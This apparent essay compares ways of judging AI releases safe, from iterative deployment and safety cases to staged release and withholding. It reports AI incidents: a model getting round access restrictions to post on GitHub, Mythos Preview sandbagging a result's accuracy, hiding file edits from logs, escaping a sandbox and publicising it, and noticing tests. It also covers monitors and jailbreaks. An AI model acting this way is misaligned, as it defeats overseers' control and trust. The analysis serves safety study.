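The best-known AI version of this view is iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of gradually more capable models and using the experience with each one to make the next safer. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that if powerful AI arrived in one sudden jump, developers could only prepare in advance and treat their weaker systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld its early language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. But if progress is gradual, people can learn how to handle the next model by using the current one. OpenAI now holds this second view, and says that it learns "from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles".

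OpenAI gave an example in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It had built a model that could work alone on hard problems for very long periods, and let some staff use it under monitoring. In one experiment, the model's instructions were to share results only on an internal channel, but the public benchmark it was working on asked entrants to post theirs on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model got around the restrictions on outside access and posted its results there. Earlier models had usually given up when they met such restrictions, and OpenAI's existing tests had not caught the new behaviour.

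OpenAI paused access, turned the failures it had seen into new tests, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions instead of single actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company then restored limited access.

This is good evidence that use reveals failures that tests miss. It is weaker evidence for releasing a model to the public, because OpenAI discovered this with a small group of its own staff, and the harm was slight.

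OpenAI would use experience to decide what to test for next and which safeguards to add, but not to replace assessment before release. It still tests models beforehand under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks, and it describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI says it might limit the model to trusted users or release only tools the model had developed.

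### Evidence-based AI policy

In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that "the whole idea of estimating the probability of AGI risk is not meaningful" (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a person. Their reason is that no past data exist to calibrate the estimates.

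A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for other probabilities. Nobody can check estimates this way for a catastrophe that has never happened, so Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should not commit themselves based on such speculative probabilities. Their objection doesn't imply that the risk is small, or that counting incidents would measure it.

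Narayanan is also one of 17 researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani, who published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* in 2024. It says that if a policy is "highly committal", the risks behind it "should meet a high evidentiary standard". All 17 and three more authors published a follow-up article in *Science* in 2025.

They call for evidence not only from incident reports but also from testing, monitoring and research on marginal risk, which is the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with existing tools. By this standard, a convincing experiment could presumably justify a strict law before any disaster had occurred.

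Downer, Narayanan and Kapoor all distrust numbers that nobody can check against experience. But Downer would have kept Concorde on the ground because nobody could know that it was safe, while Narayanan and Kapoor would have governments hold back from restricting AI because nobody can know how dangerous AGI is. Which position is right depends on who should have to prove their case and on the consequences of being wrong, and distrust of forecasts doesn't settle either question.

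### The objection that a high bar favours inaction

Casper and colleagues object that waiting for strong evidence before making any rule lets companies carry on as they like. In 2024, several members of Congress urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to reject an AI safety bill, saying there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. He vetoed it, calling for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Casper and colleagues compare such arguments with those of a doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

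They also argue that developers control much of the evidence. After its launch in February 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users, but Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because opponents could use the documents in court. Even an honest record can mislead when it is short. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it was destroyed on its tenth.

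According to Casper and colleagues, the 2024 article also did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies. One was a vice-president at Meta, and others had co-founded technology companies. This is a good reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't show that its argument is wrong.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, has made a similar complaint about iterative deployment. He argues that OpenAI's post biases the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The post does say the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, but it leaves the criteria for withholding a model to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI writes and can revise.

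### The reply

The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, such as a duty to register models or report incidents. They accept that poor understanding can justify postponing substantive rules. Bommasani and his co-authors also want a registry and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's group gives regulators no particular role in either.

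People still disagree about whether governments should compel companies to produce the evidence now. I think Casper and colleagues are right that they should, because people who want the record to decide have the most to lose if nobody keeps one. By their count, only one of seven jurisdictions, the EU, had enacted a law requiring developers to report incidents as of February 2025.

The point about control also applies to engineering judgement, probably with more force. Before release, a company employs the engineers, runs most of the tests and chooses which results to publish. After release, other people can see failures too. Microsoft published no report on Bing Chat, but the public knew about its threats because users had received them. FAA reviewers missed an unstated assumption in Boeing's battery assessment, but people at Boston's airport saw the smoke when a battery failed. Many AI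 failures are much less visible, so this advantage depends on how well people report them.

The historical comparisons support both sides. By 1965 there was already strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, so the people demanding more were resisting a record that already existed. The ozone layer is a better example for Casper and colleagues. Scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and their prediction led people to look for it. If governments had dismissed the forecast until the damage appeared in the data, they would have had less reason to pay for the measurements, and less time to act if the damage had proved irreversible.

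## The case for letting engineering judgement decide

An operating record contains only harms that have already happened. That may be a tolerable way to learn about a lift that gets stuck, but not about a failure that could kill thousands of people, because the failure would enter the record only after it had happened. A record also covers only the conditions in which people have used the system. Someone who understands why a system behaves as it does can sometimes predict what it will do in new conditions. People who would let engineering judgement decide think this is the only way to learn about the worst harms in time to prevent them.

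Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the unfounded fear that a civil nuclear reactor might blow up like an atomic bomb. By design, the core doesn't contain enough fissile material for that, so no operator error or earthquake can make it happen. People can accept this argument without a long record of reactor operation. If the core did contain enough, engineers would have to argue that a meltdown was very unlikely to bring the material together in a dangerous arrangement, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider a much weaker argument because it relies on a probability.

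British regulators came to rely on arguments of this kind partly because they had been writing rules too late. Before 1974, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, they mostly waited for accidents, then prescribed a specific precaution against each known danger, and could not keep up with new technology. A 1974 law set goals instead and left companies to work out how to meet them. Safety cases then became common in high-risk industries. Regulations in 1992 required them offshore, after an explosion and fires on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people.

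A first release therefore has to rest on analysis, even when the developer borrows another system's record.

### Building a safety case

In a safety case, the developer sets out that analysis so that other people can challenge it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) stresses that reviewers should presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. The developer has to explain why its test results mean the system is safe enough. Presenting the results alone, or a checklist of good practices, is not enough.

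Suppose a company wants to show that its new model would give a novice no significant help with a biological weapon. The company would be making what Buhl and colleagues call an "inability argument", that the model isn't capable enough to cause the harm. This is the simplest kind of argument. For a more capable model, the company would have to argue that its safeguards work, or that the model won't use its dangerous abilities.

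The company starts with hazard analysis, which means listing the ways the model could cause harm in the setting where people will use it. Biosecurity specialists decide which kinds of help would make a real difference to someone without training.

The next step is to state the top claim, which the whole case has to support. The claim needs a scope, such as one model offered through a monitored online service for one year, and a definition of "significant". In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the model has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Someone then has to judge how much help to a novice would push the risk over that limit, because there is no record of such events to calculate it from.

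The company then breaks the top claim into sub-claims and attaches evidence to each. This example has five sub-claims, and the argument fails if any of them is false.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What experts must judge |
|---|---|---|
| The company has identified every kind of help that matters | Consultation with specialists | Whether the list is complete |
| The tests represent those kinds of help | A comparison of the test tasks with the real ones | Whether a harmless stand-in is a fair substitute |
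| The testers drew out the model's full ability | Results with different prompts and tools | Whether more effort would have raised the scores |
| A model with these scores gives no significant help | Scores compared with a limit set in advance | Where the limit should be |
| The model won't become much more capable during the year | Forecasts of better prompts and tools | How much margin to allow |

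Only the scores are measured directly; conclusions about safety are inferred from them. Bloomfield and Rushby call this inference a step "from something measured to something useful", and they want the developer to write down the assumption that justifies it.

They have developed a method called Assurance 2.0 for building safety cases sceptically. One of its rules is to ask how much a piece of evidence changes the assessor's mind. In symbols, if C is the claim and E the evidence, one measure of the evidence's weight is:

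weight = P(C given E) − P(C)

If an assessor was 90% sure of a claim before a test and 92% sure after it, the test added only 2 percentage points to her confidence. She should also ask whether she would have seen the same result if the claim were false. A capable model will fail a test if the testers prompt it badly, so a low score from a hurried test is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

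### Searching for defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, describe three types, which are easy to see in the biological example:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as an outside trial in which the model did help novices.
- An undermining defeater is a flaw in the evidence, such as a mistake in how the testers marked the answers.
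- An undercutting defeater breaks the link between sound evidence and the claim. The model may have done badly on short written questions, but these may reveal little about the help it could give over several weeks.

Under Assurance 2.0, the company must refute each defeater, change the model or the argument to address it, or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Until the company does so, the affected claim and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported.

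People who have spent months building a case for release are badly placed to find its flaws. Barrett and colleagues compare them to a defence lawyer, whose one-sidedness does no harm as long as there is a prosecutor. They suggest that the team first attack its own case, then give it to colleagues who did not work on it, and finally to outsiders. In one example they cite, external reviewers of a missile defence system found that it might launch by accident. One person involved said they found the problem partly because they were not inclined to confirm that the system was safe.

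### How confidence shrinks

The last step is to judge how likely the whole argument is to be right. Suppose experts are 95% sure of each of the five sub-claims, that this figure deserves to be taken at face value, and that the sub-claims are independent. The probability that all five are true is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

An argument that rests on five claims, each of which looks nearly certain, can still have a 23% chance of being wrong somewhere. The model may be safe even if the argument for its safety is faulty, so this is not a 23% chance of an attack. But to be 95% sure of the whole argument, the experts would need to be about 99% sure of each claim.

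The sub-claims are unlikely to be fully independent, because the same team may have run all the tests. A more cautious method adds up the doubts about each sub-claim. Five doubts of 5% total 25%, so the argument is at least 75% likely to hold, whether or not the sub-claims are independent. If the errors tend to occur together, the true figure could be as high as 95%.

Barrett and colleagues did this calculation for a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, the claim that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. The claim depended on seven elements, including an assumption that staff would follow the emergency procedure under pressure. To be 95% sure of the claim, an assessor would have to be about 99.3% sure of each element. With less generous figures, such as a 60% chance of detecting every new attack within a day, confidence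 in the claim fell to about 20%, or to zero under the cautious method.

Under this arithmetic, a more thorough case scores worse. A developer who writes down a hidden assumption adds another number below 1 to the multiplication, even though the argument was just as shaky before. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby would use the percentages to compare versions of an argument and find its weakest parts, not to decide whether the total is high enough. Barrett and colleagues agree, and cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence and one had a positive view.

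Supporting the same claim with two different arguments can restore some confidence. If each has a 90% chance of being sound and either would be enough, the chance that both are unsound is only 1%, provided that they fail independently. Somebody has to judge whether the arguments are independent, as with an aircraft's two engines.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers use structured methods such as Assurance 2.0 to assess their confidence as models become more dangerous. They also recommend that the field develop standard guidelines for these assessments, because they knew of none for frontier AI, and that people from outside the company help search for defeaters.

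Barrett and colleagues also tried replacing the human experts with 50 simulated ones, all run on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The simulated panel put the probability that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down at 67%, and repeated runs gave similar answers. The estimate is therefore reproducible, but agreement among copies of one model is weak evidence that it is right. The researchers expect human experts to remain involved for now.

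### Where aircraft engineering goes wrong

Aviation's experience suggests that the safety requirements in a safety case, and the assumptions behind them, deserve the most suspicion. Engineers verify a system by checking that it meets its safety requirements. They validate the requirements by checking that a system that met them would be safe. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, even though the usual methods are fairly basic: code review, analysis with software tools, and testing. They trace the failures to validation, and often further back, to an unidentified hazard or wrong assumptions about the conditions in which the aircraft would fly.

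Their example is the Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down. MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle at which air meets the aircraft, and the engineers had not addressed the failure of a single sensor. The 787's battery is a similar case because it could meet its specification and still be dangerous.

Novelty causes most of its problems when engineers validate a system's requirements. With a precise specification, they can verify a new system in much the same way as an old one, because they have both the system and the specification to compare. To validate the requirements, they have to compare them with everything that might happen in the world. Past accidents have revealed much of the list of hazards for a conventional airliner, but the list for a new kind of machine is incomplete, and nobody knows which hazards are missing.

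Engineering judgement is weakest where there is no record to consult, which is a problem for people who want it to decide. The problem is worse for frontier AI because one model may write software, advise patients and help run a factory, so its developer can't describe the conditions of use in advance. The developer also can't rely on verification, which is aviation's strength, because nobody has written a full specification of what a model learns.

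Bloomfield and Rushby propose reducing how much engineers need to foresee. Nuclear engineers design for the worst credible event of each kind, such as the largest credible tsunami, instead of trying to predict every event. They also add separate protection systems that monitor a few quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow, and don't need a detailed model of the core. Boeing's steel battery enclosure worked on a similar principle. For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby admit that listing enough worst cases may be difficult. Core temperature also has no obvious equivalent for a model's answers to a novice's questions.

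### The Nimrod and "paper safety"

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during mid-air refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. The aircraft's safety case, finished 18 months earlier, should have identified the danger.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, describes a failed safety assessment of the Nimrod aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work. Haddon-Cave found that it left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the one that destroyed the aircraft, and gave its customer the impression that the job was complete. The Ministry of Defence's team then rated the fire hazard "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The assessment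 took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

A safety case can become paperwork that confirms a decision already made. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) called this "paper safety". He complained that people wrote safety cases to argue that an aircraft was safe when they should have been asking what might make it unsafe. Nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped to write its safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

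Yet he also called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the ministry to keep them. He recommended that the armed forces write their own, keep them short and give a major role to the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that authors would stop assuming the aircraft was safe. The reforms have only partly worked. The Military Aviation Authority, which now regulates British military aircraft, still says "safety case" and has found that all too often the document is a store of evidence with no coherent argument connecting it.

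The Nimrod case also counts against relying on operating records. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The record contained warnings, including a history of fuel leaks and a ruptured duct on another Nimrod in 2004, but people paid more attention to the years without a disaster.

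These are strong reasons to do the analysis properly, but they don't prove that safety cases reduce accidents. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence either way, although most practitioners think safety cases work. After reviewing six British industries, Sujan (2016) suggested that hospitals might do better to use safety cases to describe their risks than to prove to a regulator that the risks are acceptable. An author who doesn't have to prove that has less reason to hide an unresolved hazard.

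### What AI safety cases leave out

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan, safety and law researchers at the University of York, object that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without much of the practice behind it. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep it up to date until the system is retired. Most AI safety cases start with a finished model and are based on tests not having found anything wrong. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that tests are only one part of the argument for its safety.

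They also find the hazard analysis unsystematic. AI researchers often consider only catastrophes, which one influential paper defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. But a model that pursues the wrong goal could cause harm on any scale, and this definition leaves it unclear when such a model becomes a hazard. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers can't cite other industries' experience as a reason to trust their safety cases unless they adopt those industries' methods.

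They sketch an alternative with controls at every stage. For weapons-related knowledge, a developer would first consider what goes into the training data, then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further safeguards, and record what risk remains and who accepted it. To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, they suggest a British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". The person responsible may stop when further precautions would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. But someone must still estimate how much each precaution would reduce the risk, which is hard for a catastrophe that has never happened.

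The criticism fits much of the early work, though not all of it. Buhl and colleagues mention that some industries start the safety case before development and keep updating it, although their own example concerns release. The older practice also has limits when applied to AI. An engine designer usually knows what effect a design change will have, but an AI developer who removes dangerous documents from the training data still has to test the finished model to find out whether that made enough difference. Starting early still helps, because by release day the developer can't change the training data without training the model again.

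## The cases for staged release and for withholding release

Supporters of staged release and of withholding release agree that neither engineering judgement nor the operating record is enough to show that a system is safe on release day. They disagree about whether society can withstand the first failures and learn from them.

### Positive Trust Balance

A self-driving car's developer wants to show that the car will kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, point out that only large-scale use can give much confidence in the car's safety, but the developer can't justify large-scale use without that confidence.

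In one hypothetical example, a developer of self-driving cars has simulated 10 billion miles, based the simulations on 100 million miles of road data, and driven 10 million test miles without incident. An event that happens once in 100 million miles, on average, has a 37% chance of never appearing in that road data. One such gap hardly matters, but there may be many kinds of rare event. If there were 1,000, each equally rare, the data would miss about 370 of them, and cars on the road would meet one of those 370 about every 270,000 miles. If 1 in 100 of these encounters killed someone, the cars would have a fatal crash about every 27 million miles. A developer aiming for one per 100 million miles would miss its target by a wide margin, despite a perfect test record.

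Koopman and Wagner's solution is an approach they call Positive Trust Balance. The developer must still expect the car to be safe enough, but doesn't have to prove it with high confidence before release. In return, it has to do four things:

- test, simulate and analyse the car as far as is practicable
- follow established engineering standards, and avoid known bad practices such as training the software on data meant for testing it
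- monitor the cars in use, investigate every incident and near miss, and fix the causes
- maintain a safety culture that the public can see into.

The last item is there partly to prevent companies from abusing the others. Koopman and Wagner explicitly rule out releasing a poor system with a promise to fix it later through updates. Even a small pilot needs a prior judgement that the car is safe enough for it.

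They also reject the traditional product recall, in which a manufacturer waits for a clear pattern of accidents before acting. They prefer safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a specific claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to revise the argument. For example, a safety case might allow one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident wouldn't disprove that claim, but a run of them across the fleet would.

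This approach uses both kinds of evidence. Engineers make predictions, which are checked against the operating record. Koopman and Wagner consider it essential that the developer commit to acting on bad news, but the weak point of their approach is that it has no way to enforce that commitment.

### What a first stage can reveal

Drug companies have staged their releases for decades. A new drug usually goes to a few dozen volunteers, then a few hundred patients, then a few thousand, before a regulator decides whether the company may sell it. Doctors keep reporting side effects once the drug is on sale, because even the largest trials are usually too small to reveal rare ones.

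If a product seriously harms 1 user in 10,000, the expected number of cases is the number of users divided by 10,000. If one user's risk doesn't affect another's, the chance of seeing no cases is 0.9999 raised to the power of the number of users.

| Users in the stage | Expected cases | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 3,000 (a large drug trial) | 0.3 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
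| 100,000 | 10 | Less than 0.01% |

If a system seriously harms one user in 10,000, a stage of 1,000 users will probably reveal no cases. A stage of 100,000 should reveal about ten, which is enough to notice if the harm is otherwise uncommon and someone is looking for it. Those ten people will have suffered serious harm, but a release to 100 million people would have harmed about 10,000.

Staged release is worthwhile when harms come one at a time. But if each case is a catastrophe, the stage of 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of causing one, and the stage of 100,000 is almost certain to. A smaller stage reduces the chance of a catastrophe, but it reduces the chance of learning anything by just as much, because developers learn of the danger only when a catastrophe happens.

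Near misses can get around this problem. If there are 100 near misses for every serious harm, a stage of 1,000 users should produce about ten near misses and only 0.1 harms, so the developer could probably fix the cause before anyone got hurt. Staging can therefore work even for very severe harms, if milder and more frequent incidents come first and the developer recognises them as warnings.

The early users also have to resemble the later ones. Drug companies try to test a drug on people with the disease it treats, but an AI developer that vets its first users keeps out the people most likely to misuse the model. If 1 in 10,000 members of the public would use it for a serious crime and none of the vetted users would, the developer could observe a million vetted users and learn nothing about that risk.

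There are two more reasons to be careful when comparing AI releases to drug trials. Any harm from a trial drug falls mostly on the people who agreed to take it, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack never agreed to the risk. And a regulator decides whether a drug can go on sale, while AI companies have mostly decided for themselves whether to release their systems.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

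Anthropic's own staff were the first people to use Claude Mythos Preview widely. The company was worried enough about the model's abilities that, for the first time, it held a model back for 24 hours of safety testing before wide internal use. The tests found no reason to stop, and staff got an early version on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a report on its abilities and risks, says the worst behaviour appeared only after that, during monitored internal use. Once, the model obtained the exact answer to a problem by a forbidden method, then reasoned that its submission shouldn't look too accurate. Another time, it edited files without permission and kept the changes out of the log. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions, and adjusted the training in response.

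The 24-hour test missed this behaviour partly because it was rare and tended to occur in long working sessions, which are hard to simulate. Attempts to get around restrictions appeared in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's responses, and clear dishonesty in fewer than 1 in 500,000. At those rates a small trial will probably find nothing serious, as happened in Anthropic's small pilot with outside partners.

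In April, under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations that maintain important software and allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's written risk policy did not require this restriction, but the company imposed it because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without help.

The restricted stage showed Anthropic how slowly flaws get fixed, which no test of the model alone would have revealed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, and knew of only 75 that they had fixed. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. The number of fixes would probably rise, because the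 industry's usual 90-day repair period had not yet ended. Still, a head start helps defenders much less if they can't repair software as fast as the model finds flaws in it.

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that the company withheld the details and in effect asked people to trust it. Anthropic had already addressed this sort of concern by saying that details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. It also had 1,752 of the supposedly serious open-source flaws checked, mostly by outside security firms. The checks found that 91% were real and 62% were serious. This is decent evidence that the model could find flaws, but the public still couldn't check the partners' much larger total.

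On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners. It also said that general release would need very strong safeguards, which Anthropic and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop". One week later, the company released Claude Fable 5, a new model in the same class, to everyone. Axios's *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the move from restricted to public release took less than three months.

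Anthropic said at the launch that its safeguards were now strong enough. The main ones were classifiers, separate AI systems that screen each request. If a request concerned hacking, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model usually answered it instead. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden uses, without finding one. The UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a short test.

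The decision to release Fable 5 rested mainly on engineering judgement and tests. The restricted stage gave Anthropic time to build the safeguards, but its users were vetted defenders, so it couldn't show how well the safeguards would hold up against criminals.

Several other questions were still open in June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 rates the risk of the model acting against its users' or developer's wishes as very low, but notes that general access created new ways for the model to do harm, such as undermining research at other AI companies. The company judged that the model fell short of Anthropic's threshold for helping to create new biological weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. METR, an independent evaluator, tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, though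 it thought the model probably could not reliably automate long research projects.

Staging also depends on the developer noticing near misses and small failures, which otherwise give no warning. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published seven weeks after the release, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The company learned this by reviewing old transcripts. Its search of 141,000 transcripts missed a fourth case, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

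### What a developer can take back

Fable 5 had been available for three days when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using it. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it cut off everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June. A script run by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) got its last answer from the model at 9:57pm and an error message at 9:59pm. Anthropic had taken less than five hours to withdraw a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It could do so because Fable 5 is a hosted model, meaning it runs on computers the company controls and customers send it requests over the internet.

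The repair was quick too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, whereas the 787 was grounded for more than three months.

Anthropic disputed whether the withdrawal was justified. It found that much weaker models could produce the same results that Amazon had reported for Fable 5, and argued that if such a narrow finding were enough to recall a model, AI companies could hardly release anything. It also acknowledged that the industry had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is, and proposed scoring each one on how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily others could discover it. Koopman and Wagner's approach requires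 thresholds of this kind before release. Without them, the company and the government had to argue about what counted as failure after people had come to depend on the model.

A developer can't recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep them, copy them and run the model on their own computers without having to use the developer's classifiers. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5, the order of 12 June would have had almost no effect on people who already had a copy. A developer that plans to publish weights can still stage the release by offering the model as a hosted service first.

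Switching off a hosted model doesn't undo the effects it has already had. A criminal who used it to find a software flaw will still know about the flaw. Competitors may have trained their own models on its answers, which Anthropic tries to detect and prevent. In one test, an early version of Mythos Preview escaped from a restricted computer, as instructed, and then, without being asked, posted details of how it had done so on several public websites. Recall therefore works best against harms that build up slowly.

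### The case for withholding

Advocates of withholding release begin with harms that would be done before anyone could react. The engineer who wrote for MIRI says that when an accident could kill hundreds or thousands of people, a mature industry assesses the risk at length, adds several layers of protection, and doesn't go ahead if it still can't reach the required confidence.

The engineer distinguishes evident failures, which operators notice in normal use, from hidden ones, which they don't. For example, a driver notices a flat tyre but may not discover a flat spare until it is needed. Staged release can correct evident failures if they are not too severe, but it may miss hidden ones. The engineer fears that AI training turns evident failures into hidden ones. If developers train a model until it stops misbehaving in their tests, it may have learned to behave well, or to recognise tests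 and deceive its testers.

There is some evidence for this worry. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview was privately considering whether it was being tested. The company thought this rate was too low to change its overall conclusions and saw no sign of a hidden long-term goal. But good results from the first stage of a release are weaker evidence of safety if the model can tell that it is in that stage.

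To discuss how safe a system would have to be, the engineer cites the physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Some of the scientists worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Before they had done the calculations, Compton reportedly decided to leave the project if the probability was above 3 in 1,000,000. The story is second-hand, since the essay takes it from a website accompanying a book about AI risk, but it is a useful example of someone choosing a limit before knowing whether the project would meet it.

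In a 2023 survey, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The lower figure is about 17,000 times Compton's limit. The engineer admits that the comparison is rough, since the survey asked about the whole field rather than one project in one year. Even if 100 models shared the 5% equally, though, each would carry a risk of 500 in a million, more than 160 times Compton's limit. Narayanan and Kapoor raise the better objection that nobody can check such estimates against past data.

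Physicists understood the relevant laws well enough to calculate whether the bomb met Compton's limit. Nobody can yet calculate the probability that an AI model will cause a catastrophe precisely enough to show that it is below 3 in a million, so demanding that standard amounts to a ban until the science improves. The engineer accepts this, and favours an international agreement not to build superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, until humanity knows how to build it safely.

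The engineer very roughly estimates that such a ban would reduce the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that a huge investment in safety research would reduce it by another factor of 10. At best, the two together would cut a 5% risk to 50 in a million, still about 17 times Compton's limit of 3 in a million. The engineer doesn't expect anyone to reach that limit, but would like AI companies to publish their estimates of the risk that remains after their precautions. Anthropic's system cards describe this risk in words such as "very low", which no one can compare with a numerical limit.

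This argument is mainly about superintelligence, and it doesn't follow that Anthropic should have withheld Fable 5. It also applies less to releasing a model than to building and running one. Mythos Preview's worst incidents happened inside Anthropic before the company announced the model. Withholding a model from the public keeps it away from criminals, but doesn't stop it from causing a disaster from inside its developer's network.

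### The costs of delay and the problem of rivals

Delaying a release can also harm people. Koopman and Wagner want self-driving cars on the road soon because human drivers cause so many crashes. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, helped its scientists do parts of drug design about ten times faster, and that 9 of 14 protein targets yielded strong candidates. Most drug candidates fail, but if even a few succeed, a delay of several years would lead to deaths that those drugs could have prevented.

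People who would withhold release can reply that a delay postpones most of the benefits, while extinction ends them permanently. This argument is convincing if the risk of extinction is a few per cent, but much less so if it is one in a billion. A delay also denies the benefits to patients who die waiting. The argument for withholding release is weaker for self-driving cars, because a badly designed car can kill many people but not everyone, and its developer can take it off the road.

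A developer can also compromise between staging and withholding by releasing the abilities it thinks it can control and keeping back the others. Fable 5, for example, diverted most questions about biology to a weaker model, so the public got a model that was very good at programming, while most biologists had to wait to use it for their work.

The other objection is that rivals may release the technology anyway. Anthropic predicted in June that many companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. If so, a company that withholds its model for longer than that gives up the benefits without preventing the harm.

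This is a good argument for giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did, but a weaker one for releasing a model to the public, because a second dangerous model usually adds to the danger from the first. Companies can also use each other's models to justify their own releases. Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly on the grounds that its risks were comparable to those of models already on sale. If every company reasons this way, the accepted level of risk can rise with each release. The MIRI engineer proposes an international agreement, since one company can't solve the problem by holding back. Whether that would help depends on how likely governments are to reach such an agreement and enforce it.

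### Questions that evidence can address

The four views differ partly on values. No study will show how many lives saved by new drugs would justify a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction. But each view also relies on claims that people can check.

The case for letting engineering judgement decide on release depends on experts having been reasonably accurate about technologies without precedent. If they have often been wrong by a factor of 400, as Boeing was, even a careful safety case deserves much less trust.

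People can base a release decision on a model's operating record only if they can collect enough data, before the developer replaces the model, to show that a serious harm is rare. Otherwise, the record has to be valid evidence about the next model.

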